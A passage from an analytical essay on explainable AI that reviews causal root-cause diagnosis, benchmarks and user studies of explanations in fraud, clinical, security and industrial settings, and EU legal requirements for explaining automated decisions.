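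A second reply is that vendors could guarantee some smoothness. Günther and colleagues prove that a gradient becomes informative, even for a broad class of functions, if it comes with a radius within which the gradient changes only at a stated rate. A guarantee can also make a counterfactual more useful. Suppose a payment of 300 euros would have scored 0.40, the threshold for a flag is 0.50, and the score can change by at most 0.001 per euro. Then, with everything else unchanged, any payment above 200 and below 400 euros would also have escaped the flag.

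Only the developer or someone who can inspect the classifier can provide the guarantee, because a finite number of queries can't establish it for an arbitrary classifier. The guarantee also suits some classifiers better than others. A decision tree's score jumps from one value to another, and some inputs, such as whether a payee is familiar or new, can't change in small steps.

The third reply is that people can use explanations to form hypotheses and then test them. A developer who learns from LIME that a classifier relies on the word "Posting" can delete the word from fresh messages and see whether the labels change. This is consistent with the theorems, since the conclusion rests on the test. Günther and colleagues accept explanations as a useful heuristic for exploring data and finding bugs, but object to relying on untested explanations where the stakes are high.

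One way to study whether explanations suggest better hypotheses than people would find without them is to use classifiers whose correct explanation is known. Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025), in *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*, did this with logical formulae, for which they could calculate each input's degree of responsibility exactly. On the harder formulae, in which switching an input on can push the result either way, their query-only tool B-ReX identified the most responsible inputs in 34% to 78% of cases. A program for Shapley values did so in 15% to 40% of cases, and Kernel SHAP in less than 4%.

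The comparison favours B-ReX, which is designed to estimate responsibility, while SHAP measures something else. The formulae were also small. With 10 yes-or-no inputs, 1,024 queries reveal the classifier's output for every combination, so nobody needs an explanation tool to predict it.

A more decisive experiment would use classifiers of realistic size with faults planted by researchers. One group of analysts would get explanations, and another would get the same number of queries to use as they liked. Both would then try to find the faults and predict the classifier's output on new cases. If the first group did better, explanations would be worth having despite the theorems. Vendors could help settle how smooth their classifiers are by measuring how fast the scores can change and publishing the limits.

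## Where the causal model comes from and what happens when it is wrong

The main objection to layered systems is that they replace a classifier nobody can interpret with a causal model that may be false. A false model can do more harm than an unexplained score because it gives the operator a specific but wrong cause and repair.

Past records often can't show whether the model is right. Suppose a plant's records give these probabilities for its pumps:

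| | High vibration | Normal vibration |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance overdue | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Maintenance on time | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Half of the pumps vibrate, including 80% of the overdue ones and 20% of the others. The manager wants to know whether hiring technicians to end the delays would help. At least three explanations fit the records:

| Explanation | Chance of high vibration once the delays end |
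|---|---|
| Parts wear out when maintenance is late, so the pump vibrates | 0.2 |
| Technicians put off work on vibrating pumps because it takes longer | 0.5 |
| Heavy demand strains the pumps and leaves no time to stop them for maintenance | 0.5 |

Each explanation can reproduce the four probabilities exactly. Heavy demand does so if it occurs half the time and makes each problem about 89% likely, compared with 11% otherwise. Ten more years of records would make the four numbers more precise but would not show which explanation is right. If the manager wrongly blames late maintenance, the plant will pay for the technicians and half its pumps will still vibrate.

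### Four sources of causal knowledge

Engineers can get many of the causal graph's arrows from the system's design. If a website calls a database, a slow database makes the website slow, so the causal arrow points the opposite way to the call. *Robust Root Cause Diagnosis using In-Distribution Interventions* (2025) describes how reversing the calls gives the causal graph for PetShop, a test application for pet adoption. The true equations are still unknown. Design documents show which influences the designers built in, but not how strong they are. They also leave out influences nobody intended, such as one pump shaking the floor under another.

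Experts can fill some of these gaps, but asking about every pair of 20 variables takes 190 questions, so some researchers ask a language model instead. *Sequential Causal Discovery with Noisy Language Model Priors* (2025) uses a prompt that offers seven answers for each pair, including a hidden common cause and several versions of "not sure". Including these options is sensible because an expert who has to draw an arrow will draw one, even when unsure. But the prompt also asks for more answers that name an arrow or a hidden cause, which encourages guessing. Someone still has to check whether what an expert believes is correct.

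Discovery algorithms look for causal structure in the records. PC, one of the best known, starts by connecting every pair of variables. It then removes a connection if the two variables are independent, either overall or with other variables held fixed. These tests sometimes also reveal which way a causal arrow points. In the toy model of the cooling-water pump, clogged strainers and faulty transmitters are unrelated overall. But among hours with a low reading, a clear strainer means the transmitter must be faulty. If there are no hidden common causes, this pattern shows that both arrows point to the reading.

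Other patterns leave the direction open. If load affects temperature and temperature affects vibration, the records show the same independences as they would with both arrows reversed. Graphs that imply the same independences form a Markov equivalence class. A chain of 20 variables belongs to a class of 20 graphs, and even unlimited data would not identify the right one without further assumptions. Some algorithms add such assumptions, for instance about the shape of the noise, but they could not help the manager because the vibration table looks the same in both directions.

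The records can't show whether late maintenance causes the vibration, but the plant could test this by picking 20 pumps at random and maintaining them on time. If late maintenance is the cause, about 4 of them should vibrate, and otherwise about 10. If the manager blames the delays when 6 or fewer vibrate, he or she would miss a real effect 9% of the time and find a false one 6% of the time. The trial would not show whether heavy demand or the technicians' habits explained the delays. It would also measure only the average effect at this plant, not the cause of vibration in a particular pump.

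### CHIME: human concepts and a causal graph

All four sources need a list of variables to start from. Moshkovitz and colleagues therefore distinguish finding the concepts from finding the relations between them. Biswas, Corti and colleagues (2022), in *CHIME*, attempt both for image classifiers. Their method has four main steps:

1. Find the pixels to which the classifier's output is most sensitive.
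2. Ask online workers to name the object, its parts, its colour and its shape in those areas.
3. Draw a causal graph that connects these concepts to the label.
4. Use linear regression to estimate each concept's effect on the label, adjusting for common causes in the graph.

The team tried two sources for the graph. One was a common-sense template in which an object influences colour and shape, and all three influence the label. The other was an algorithm that used the workers' annotations to choose a direction for each pair of concepts. Fifty-eight workers completed the task, and the study collected 565 annotations on 275 images.

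To test whether CHIME could find a known fault, the team trained two networks on photographs of kitchen utensils with planted biases. In one set, the cutlery was bronze on a black background. For one of the networks, CHIME with the template ranked light bronze and black as the two strongest causes of the label "dinner cutlery". It did worse on fish slices, where it missed the green background and listed blue, the background colour of a few odd images the team had mixed in.

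The choice of graph also changed the explanations. The template and the algorithm ranked the concepts similarly for some classes, but their rankings were unrelated for others. In one case they gave similar concepts in the opposite order. The template was partly wrong here too, since the cutlery did not cause the black background.

CHIME's graph describes a classifier, so a developer could test the graph by changing an image's background from black to white and querying the classifier again. CHIME instead estimates the effects from a few hundred annotated images. When the team collected new photographs showing the strongest concepts for each class, the classifier gave the expected label in only 34% to 41% of cases on average. If it was choosing among just the three classes in the test, random guessing would have been right 33% of the time. Combining human concepts with causal discovery is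 a reasonable way to form hypotheses, but these results don't support relying on CHIME's estimates.

### Tests on failures with known causes

Cloud software is good for testing root-cause methods because engineers can break one part on purpose and so know the true cause. A large application may consist of dozens of small programs, called microservices, that depend on one another. For *The PetShop Dataset* (2023), Hardt, Orchard and colleagues injected 68 performance problems into a pet adoption application. For *RCAEval* (2024), Pham, Zhang and colleagues collected 735 failures from three applications. These failures cover 11 types of fault, according to *Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems* (2026), whereas earlier studies typically used two or three.

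A high score on such a test may not require any causal reasoning. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a deliberately simple program that counts the alerts from each service and names the one with the most as the cause. On all six parts of RCAEval that the paper used, the program ranked the right service first more often than BARO, a published statistical method. On one set of failures in a train-ticket application, it was right 80% of the time, compared with 67% for BARO. The program did well because the broken service usually had the most obvious symptoms. It lost to specialized methods on some other datasets.

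The team then built a harder test by injecting 9,152 faults into a train-ticket application with 50 services. Only 1,430 of the resulting cases passed their check for a noticeable effect on users. In these cases, 11 leading methods ranked the faulty service first 21% of the time on average, and the best method did so 37% of the time. Some methods failed when the faulty service had too little monitoring. Others relied on traffic staying steady during a failure.

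OpenRCA, another benchmark, contains 335 failures from three deployed systems. The task is to identify the faulty component, the reason and the time of each failure. The best language model originally solved about 11%, according to *Beyond Microservices* (2026). In *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, Gopal and Krishnan (2026) tried PC and three other causal discovery algorithms on part of the benchmark, with only about 30 measurements per variable for each failure. All four algorithms listed the right component among their top three less often than a rule that picked the largest anomalies. That rule had to be told which kind of measurement to look at. Without this hint, its success rate fell from 64.3% to 14.3%, which is close to chance.

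Knowledge of the particular system helped more. Gopal and Krishnan had GPT-5.2 study 70 failures from one deployment, along with the correct answers, and write rules for telling the faults apart. On 78 failures in a second deployment, these rules raised the share of fully correct answers from 14.1% to 35.9%. With rules the model wrote from only the names of the faults and measurements, the share was 19.2%.

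The model was originally instructed to prefer the component whose trouble began earliest. Removing this causal assumption raised the score without rules from 14.1% to 24.4%. Causes come before their effects, but the first readings in each half-hour record were often already abnormal, probably because of the previous failure. Newer models have overtaken GPT-5.2, so scores may well be higher now.

A correct diagnosis can also come with a wrong explanation. In *OpenRCA 2.0*, Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 language models on 500 injected failures. Because they knew where each fault started, they could trace its effects forward and check the path as well as the answer. On average, the models named at least one faulty service in 76.0% of cases, but connected it to the symptom by a verified path in only 61.5%. The models found the exact set of causes in 20.7%. So in about a fifth of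 the cases where a model named a right service, an operator could restart that service but should not trust the model's account of how the fault spread. *DataTrace* (2026) cites a similar finding for programming agents, in which up to 23.2% of successful runs reached a correct fix through chaotic or unverified steps.

### Acting on an uncertain graph

Defenders of layered systems can reply that a decision rarely depends on the whole graph. The plant manager, for example, can compare overdue and punctual pumps at times of equal demand. If demand alone explains why delays and vibration occur together, the two groups will vibrate equally often. This comparison works only if the plant recorded demand and the manager can rule out other common causes, such as the age of the pump. She also has to know that vibration doesn't cause the delays.

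When she can't rule these out, she can calculate bounds. Pumps that are maintained on time but still vibrate make up 0.1 of all pumps, and ending the delays would not affect them. Overdue pumps make up another 0.5, and anywhere from none to all of them might vibrate with timely maintenance. The chance of vibration would therefore be between 0.1 and 0.6. If timely maintenance never causes vibration, the overdue pumps that now run smoothly would continue to do so, and the upper limit falls to 0.5. The range is wide, and the data can't narrow it without further assumptions, so the manager should run a trial before hiring anyone.

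Another approach is to choose an action that works under every plausible graph. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a mortgage applicant for whom the data can't show whether savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving. The action that takes the least effort under either graph fails under the other, but changing both savings and debt works under both and takes only slightly more effort.

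Their program fits equations to each graph in the equivalence class and looks for the cheapest action that succeeds under all of them. Often there is no such action, so a second version accepts an action *a* if

Σ (weight of each graph under which *a* succeeds) ≥ 1 − ε

where the weights add up to 1 and ε is the share of the weight on which the action may fail. The table shows what happened to 1,000 simulated people when the true graph was a chain of 20 variables and all 20 possible graphs had equal weight.

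| | Must work under all 20 graphs | Must work under at least 16 |
|---|---|---|
| People who received advice | 341 | 436 |
| People for whom the advice worked | 251 | 184 |

Relaxing the requirement gave more people advice but helped fewer of them, because the advice could fail under four graphs, and the true graph was sometimes one of them. All 436 pieces of advice had passed the program's check.

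The available actions can matter more than the number of possible causal graphs. A simulated loan study with four possible graphs required advice to work under all four. It found such advice for 93.7% of applicants when they could change their savings directly, but for only 20.0% when they could not. Similarly, rebalancing a pump's shaft may stop the vibration whatever the reason for the late maintenance. However, Li and colleagues assume there are no hidden common causes, so their method would not consider whether heavy demand caused both the late maintenance and the vibration.

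A plant can also test its graph by logging each repair, the predicted effect and the result. If the graph predicts that timely maintenance will cut vibration and maintenance repeatedly doesn't, engineers know which arrow to question. The log has to include the reason for each repair, because if operators repair the worst pumps first, repairs will look less effective than they are. Occasionally choosing at random between equally reasonable actions gives much better evidence.

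Finally, a system can decline to name a cause. Gaikwad and Pandey (2026), in *The Abstention Protocol*, describe CoreSec, which diagnoses network failures in Microsoft's Azure data centres. Earlier systems there added up weighted signals and named the equipment with the highest score as the cause. In a network with thousands of switches, something is always slightly faulty, so these systems named a piece of equipment even when the network had not caused the problem. Their false positive rate was 18–22%.

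CoreSec gives each signal a role instead of a weight. For example, it needs fresh data on whether the cable between a server and its switch is carrying a signal before it can attribute a fault to that cable, and it abstains without them. A certain kind of timeout is enough evidence by itself. Error counts must be consistent with a fault but can't establish one alone. CoreSec also uses the network's layout, attributing the fault to a larger switch if at least two-thirds of the switches below it look unhealthy.

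Over three years and more than 700,000 incidents, false positives fell below 1%. CoreSec's abstention rate also fell, from 10% at first to 1.5% in the most recent six months. When a system does abstain, the operator needs to know what is missing. *JustDiag!* (2026) proposes recording the evidence, the alternatives considered, any remaining contradictions, and whether the investigation ended with an answer or unresolved doubt.

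### Which fields know enough?

Causal knowledge is best for engineered plants, because people designed them, diagrammed their connections and can test repairs on many similar machines. Microservices are engineered too, but even with good documentation, diagnosis often fails when monitoring is patchy or a fault spreads in an unexpected way. Azure's network is easier to diagnose because it repeats the same few types of component in a known layout. A pumping station is similar if it has enough instruments.

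In medicine, the evidence is stronger for some causal questions than for others. Randomized trials show the average effect of many treatments, so a hospital can often justify an arrow from a drug to an outcome. It usually has weaker evidence about why a particular patient is getting worse, and the pneumonia records show how badly ordinary hospital data can mislead. A causal model can therefore help doctors choose between well-tested treatments, but when a patient's decline is unexplained, it is safer to use the model to choose the next test.

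Credit is even harder to model causally. A bank knows its own approval rule, so it can say what balance would be enough today. But salary, savings and debt affect one another differently from person to person and as the economy changes, and no lender can assign salaries at random to measure those effects. Nobody knows the true equations for household finances, so by Karimi and colleagues' proof, no lender can guarantee recourse. A lender could still randomize things it controls, such as which of two reasonable pieces of advice an applicant receives, and track the results. Until it has done so, it can tell applicants what balance they need, but it should not promise that a raise will bring them to that balance.

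## Do explanations help operators decide better?

An explanation can be correct and still not help the person who reads it. Sceptics think most operators instead need evidence that the classifier works and a procedure for acting on its output. Patients benefited from aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they benefit from lithium although nobody is sure how it steadies their moods. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies for decades because of a convincing theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that the theory was wrong. On this view, a nurse with a flagged patient needs to know that someone has tested the classifier on similar patients, that its scores match the actual risks, and what the ward's procedure is. A plausible explanation may only make her trust the flag more than she should.

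In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) doubt that current explanation methods can support decisions about individual patients. They would prefer that developers validate their models rigorously, internally and on outside data, and they warn against requiring explainability for clinical use.

But validation measures averages. If 100 patients have a well-calibrated score of 0.1, about ten of them are getting worse, and the nurse can't tell from the score whether her patient is one of the ten. The cerebral palsy specialist whom Sporsem and colleagues observed had this problem when a risk of 1% did not fit what she had just seen in her examination.

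Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, argue that hospitals don't have to choose between testing and explaining. They concede that a heatmap over a kidney doesn't show that the network recognized a kidney, but point out that each entry in a health record has a plain meaning. If the explanation names body mass index and glucose, a doctor can judge whether that makes sense for this patient. She might also notice that the classifier treated a worrying lab result as harmless, and discount the prediction. They also reject the comparison with aspirin, because the user of a complex device has to know how it can fail, which is why hospitals let only specialists operate x-ray machines.

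This argument is strongest when the operator has information that the classifier lacked. Suppose an explanation attributes a high score to a new device, but the customer has told the analyst that the device is an old one. The analyst can then see that the score is probably too high. If she has only the data that the classifier used, she has much less to check the explanation against.

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) says that an explanation can make clinicians who work with a classifier more accurate even if it only approximates the classifier, and experiments can test this claim.

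### Five ways to measure a better decision

Researchers don't agree on what a successful explanation should achieve. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 100 user studies and sorted their measures into six categories. For an operator, five outcomes matter most: agreement with the classifier, correct decisions, decision time, detection of the classifier's errors, and choice of the right action.

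An explanation can lead operators to follow more of a classifier's correct verdicts but also more of its wrong ones. Suppose a classifier is right about 90 payments out of 100. An analyst who sees only the score follows 81 of the 90 correct verdicts and 5 of the 10 wrong ones. With a reassuring explanation, she follows 88 of the correct verdicts and 9 of the wrong ones.

| | Score alone | Score with explanation |
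|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the classifier | 86 of 100 | 97 of 100 |
| Correct decisions | 86 of 100 | 89 of 100 |
| Classifier's errors detected | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Correct decisions if the classifier is right only 70 times | 78 of 100 | 71 of 100 |

A study that counted correct decisions would show that the explanation helps the analyst. But she has almost stopped noticing the classifier's errors, a problem researchers call overreliance. If criminals change their methods and the classifier gets worse, she will do worse than she would have without the explanation.

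A study can't detect overreliance if the advice is never wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* acknowledges that it showed participants only correct advice, so anything that increased agreement with the advice would also have increased accuracy.

An operator who correctly accepts a classifier's output that a pump is faulty may still choose the wrong action, such as cleaning the filter when the bearing is worn.

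### Fraud analysts and real payments

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) reports one of the first experiments in which professionals did their usual task with real data. Three fraud analysts reviewed past payments to an online shop, all of which the shop's deployed classifier had been unsure about. The analysts first saw only the payment details, then also the classifier's score, and finally an explanation as well. The explanation listed the six features that contributed most according to LIME, SHAP or a similar tool called TreeInterpreter.

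Half of the payments were fraudulent, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The analysts were right 62.0% of the time with the details alone and 51.0% with the score. With explanations they were right 56.5% to 59.7% of the time. The difference between having explanations and having the score alone was not statistically significant, though the paper's abstract presents it as an improvement. The score cut the average decision time from 60 seconds to 45.

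*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) reports a second experiment with the same analysts, on payments they had not seen before. To make the task more realistic, the researchers used the actual fraud rate among such payments, 15%, and let the analysts pass doubtful payments to a senior colleague. They also added two kinds of fake explanation, one listing features at random and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of the customer's internet address. The analysts reviewed 500 payments with each display.

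The main measure was "percent dollar regret", the share of possible revenue that the shop loses through wrong decisions. With the values that the team chose, it is

regret = (0.8 × value of genuine payments blocked + 3 × value of frauds approved) / (4 × value of all genuine payments)

Approving a fraud of $100 therefore costs $300, which includes penalties and the risk of attracting more fraud. Blocking a genuine payment of $100 costs $80, because the customer may give up on the purchase or stop using the shop. Each genuine payment counts four times in the denominator because a satisfied customer is likely to come back.

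| Analysts saw the payment details and... | Regret | Average time | Correct decisions | Frauds caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 9.5% | 79 s | 76.6% | 48.6% |
| Score | 8.9% | 51 s | 82.2% | 49.3% |
| Score and SHAP | 9.7% | 67 s | 81.9% | 38.4% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 s | 80.9% | 40.5% |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 58 s | 83.2% | 38.7% |
| Score and random features | 9.0% | 56 s | 82.7% | 38.7% |
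| Score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 s | 81.2% | 29.9% |

The score made the analysts faster, partly because they referred fewer payments to a senior colleague, and the team counted each referral as 10 minutes. The real explanations slowed them down again without improving their decisions, and did no better than the fake ones. The analysts caught fewer frauds with every kind of explanation, but they saw only about 75 frauds with each display, and the differences between the real explanations and the score alone were not statistically significant.

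Accuracy is a poor guide here. Someone who approved every payment would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were with any display. If all the payments were the same size, that person's regret would be about 13%, higher than in any row of the table. Showing analysts the score raised their accuracy by more than five points but hardly changed their regret, because they blocked fewer genuine customers but missed about as many frauds.

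The analysts felt better informed than they were. They said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and of 27% to 36% with the real explanations. They rated the fake explanations much lower than the real ones, but decided about equally well with either. In interviews afterwards, they said the explanations had helped them see where to look, but they wanted more context, such as how the highlighted features compared with their organization's past decisions.

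Only three analysts took part, and they saw the displays in a fixed order, so practice could have affected the results. SHAP was the first explanation they saw and slowed them most, and by the end they may have learned to ignore explanations. Still, the second experiment is good evidence that a list of features adds little for people who can already see all the payment details.

### Clinicians and a biased model

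Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations help people notice a bad model. They recruited 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states and gave them written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest x-rays. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible. They judged two cases without a model, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from models that the team had deliberately biased. A random half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the areas of the x-ray that the model relied on.

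Working alone, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased models, and even this gain could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the heatmaps may have helped modestly, but the trial rules out a full recovery.

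University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models, which predicted a high chance of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of low bone density. To benefit from the heatmaps, a clinician diagnosing a patient would have to notice that the highlighted area was bone, guess that the model was using it to estimate age, and conclude that the prediction was worthless, which is a lot to expect.

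These results support the sceptics on one important point. When neither model had heatmaps, replacing the biased model with the standard one gained about 14 points, several times as much as adding heatmaps to the biased model. A hospital should therefore work first on tests that would expose a biased model. But a model that passes them can still fail later, when the hospital gets a new scanner or starts to see different patients, and someone on the ward then has to notice the failure.

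### Newer evidence

Later reviews mostly find that predictions help more than explanations do. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight of the studies it covered, about 16%, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a map of the important pixels. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) similarly concluded that, in studies aimed mainly at non-experts, explanations of single predictions were no better than showing the model's confidence.

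Some results are more favourable. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes an experiment in which clinicians received some wrong advice. Those who were given explanations were better overall at accepting the good advice and rejecting the bad. The review also reports overreliance in some studies, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or clinicians were short of time.

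*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) found a larger benefit. Eight professionals each marked brief disturbances in about 12 hours of patients' sleep recordings. They worked alone, with a network's unexplained suggestions, or with a transparent version that also showed the network's confidence, its threshold and the signals that contributed most. They got the help either from the start or only when reviewing their own finished work. In the review, the transparent version improved their marking of individual events by a median of about 30% over the unexplained one.

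The timing may matter as much as the content. Someone who has already marked the recording can compare her own judgment with the network's. Kraft and colleagues also cite work in which people often accepted wrong suggestions unless the interface made them stop and think. But reviewing took longer, and most participants preferred help from the start. There are two reasons for caution about the 30%. The transparent version combined several kinds of information, so nobody can tell which helped. The team also judged the marks by the clinical standard that the network had learned from, which favours people who follow the network.

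Evidence about security analysts is thinner. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) notes that few studies have measured how signals such as confidence scores affect which alerts analysts escalate, especially when one kind of mistake costs more than another. (A SOC is a security operations centre, where analysts watch for attacks on an organization's computers.)

In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2026) compared four displays in a study of 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students. Each person judged 16 simulated alerts, four per display. "Workload" is the participants' own rating out of 100.

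| Display | Correct decisions | Time | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 65% | 18.4 s | 37.5 |
| Reason in two or three sentences | 71% | 16.7 s | 42.1 |
| What would change the verdict | 78% | 21.2 s | 58.3 |
| Confidence, with a reason on request | 82% | 19.1 s | 49.6 |

The written reason was the fastest to use, but the students tended to trust it too much. Asking what would change the verdict led to better decisions but took more effort. This is plausible, because the question invites people to test the recommendation. The accuracy figures rest on only 96 decisions per display. The study's "trust calibration" score comes from a questionnaire about how much people trusted the system, so it doesn't show whether they trusted the right recommendations. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls for larger studies in real security centres.

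Analysts may get more from a system that saves them work. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), researchers working in a security centre saw analysts repeatedly collect evidence about each alert from several systems. They built an AI companion that gathers the evidence and drafts a report but leaves the verdict to the analyst. Experienced analysts could choose to use it during the last four months of the study. The gathered evidence gives an analyst something to check the alert against, but a voluntary trial without a comparison group can't show whether decisions improved.

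### Telling operators what to do

Control rooms provide the closest test of a display that covers both the plant's condition and the response. In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) had 47 people run a simulated formaldehyde plant while things went wrong. One group had a system that detected abnormal conditions, showed what had deviated, and recommended a procedure with specific values for the current situation. The other group worked without it. The system combined a probabilistic model of the plant, built from expert knowledge and physical equations, with a program trained to control the process.

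The team reports that the system reduced people's perceived workload and improved their awareness of the situation in the scenarios tested. Neither result measures whether they chose the right action. The comparison also can't show which part of the system helped, or whether a fault score alone would have worked as well.

Abbas and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that did measure decisions. Thirty-two graduate students used a system that helped them identify the right procedure for an abnormal event in a nuclear plant. The system reduced errors and decision time by 25%. The students were not experienced operators, but a clear procedure evidently helped them, as the sceptics would expect.

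None of these experiments compares a score alone, a score with feature attributions, and a display of state, cause and action. Those that test attributions ask people to classify a case, and those that recommend actions leave out the attributions. Even in such a comparison, an operator who does better with the full display may be using only the recommended action.

### A trial that would settle the question

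A decisive trial would need a fourth display, with a score and a procedure but no reasons. For the pump with high vibration and low flow, operators would see one of these:

| Display | What the operator sees |
|---|---|
| Score | Fault, 84% |
| Score and attributions | Fault, 84%, and how much vibration and flow each contributed |
| Score and procedure | Fault, 84%; inspect the pump before repairing it |
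| State, cause and action | Worn bearing 46%, blocked filter 38%, no fault 16%, and the evidence for each; inspect the pump before repairing it |

Researchers could run the trial with working operators in a simulator and plant the faults themselves, so that they know the true cause and the best action in each case. Every operator would use all four displays on different cases, in random order so that practice does not favour any one display. Operators would also learn how each case turned out, as people often do at work. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human--AI synergy* (2025), a meta-analysis, found ten studies that gave participants this kind of feedback, on tasks ranging from predicting reoffending to screening baggage.

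The trial would need some cases where the score is misleading and others where the score is right but the causal model identifies the wrong part as the cause. It should also include false attributions. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes one way to make them, by shuffling which contribution belongs to which feature without telling the doctors. If operators did equally well with shuffled attributions, the real ones would not be what helped.

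The main outcome should be the total cost of operators' actions, calculated using prices for repairs, delays and missed faults set in advance by the researchers. They should also report the five outcomes separately, because a display could reduce the average cost by speeding up easy cases while making operators miss the classifier's errors.

Researchers could first calculate the most that each display could help. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) proposes comparing real people with an ideal decision-maker who makes the best use of the same information. At the earlier repair prices, an ideal operator who knew that all of the 84% risk came from the filter would clean it at once, at a cost of 1. One who saw only the score would check first, at an expected cost of 1.84, so the fuller display could save at most 0.84. In the case in the table, checking first is the best step with or without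 the extra information, so the fuller display could save nothing. A trial of such cases would show no benefit, however well the operators understood the display.

The trial would have to be large, mainly because of the misleading cases. It would need roughly 390 of them per display to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of errors that operators notice. About 130 operators could provide these if each handled 60 cases, one in five of them misleading. These figures are rough because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. Many plants would see errors less often than one case in five, and the fraud experiments suggest that an unrealistic rate can change the result. A smaller group should therefore work with errors at the normal rate.

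If operators did as well with the score and procedure as with the full display, plants could spend their money on testing and procedures instead of causal models. If they did better with the full display, knowing the state and cause would help them more than just being told what to do. The full display might also help when the causal model was right and do harm when it was wrong. If it saved 3 per case when the model was right and cost an extra 12 when it was wrong, it would produce a net saving only at plants where the model was wrong less than 20% of the time. Each plant would have to measure its own model's error rate.

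## What the law and a successful appeal require

A refused loan applicant wants to know whether the bank made a mistake, and a true account of why the classifier gave its score may not answer that. "Your debts were too high" can correctly explain a low score both when the refusal is sound and when the debts on file belong to someone else with the same name. European and American law give people various rights to reasons for a decision, but mostly don't specify what they must show to get it reversed.

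### A customer refused a ten-euro phone contract

The leading European case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer known as CK a contract costing 10 euros a month. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had assessed CK automatically and found CK's credit insufficient. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The agency replied that its method was a trade secret.

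An Austrian court ruled against the agency in 2019, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that CK had already been given enough information. CK sued again. According to the Vienna court, the score disclosed to CK indicated very good credit, while the agency had apparently actually assessed CK as unable to pay 10 euros a month.

The court's expert listed what CK would need: the personal data used, the formula, CK's value for each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value. To check this, CK would also need the scores other people got under the same rule in the six months before and after. The court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) how much of this the GDPR requires.

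On 27 February 2025, the CJEU ruled in *Arrêt de la Cour (première chambre)* (2025), case C-203/22, that CK is entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the agency actually applied, so that CK can understand which personal data it used and how. The complexity of the calculation does not excuse the agency from this duty. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A complete mechanism-level reason could therefore fail a legal test that a few plain sentences would pass.

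For a credit profile like CK's, the CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell the person to what extent different data would have changed the result. An agency can work this out by querying its classifier. If the agency claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must show the information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests in each case. Austria could not keep a law that normally refused access when a trade secret was at stake.

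Two weeks later, Austria's data protection authority (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025) warned the finance industry's trade body that a general description of the scoring method would probably not be enough, because the answer has to concern the individual's own case.

The main purpose of this right is to let people use their rights under Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. When such a decision is allowed because of a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Having a person make the final decision does not always avoid Article 22, because the CJEU held in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Neither judgment specifies what evidence should be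 enough for a challenge to succeed.

### What operators and affected people can ask for

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for what a system's users must be able to understand and what an affected person may ask. Under Article 13, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for the deployer, meaning the organization that uses it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The system must also come with instructions that cover its accuracy, risks and limits.

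Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand what it can and cannot do, notice when it behaves abnormally, avoid relying on it too much, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. Neither article requires a separate reason for every output.

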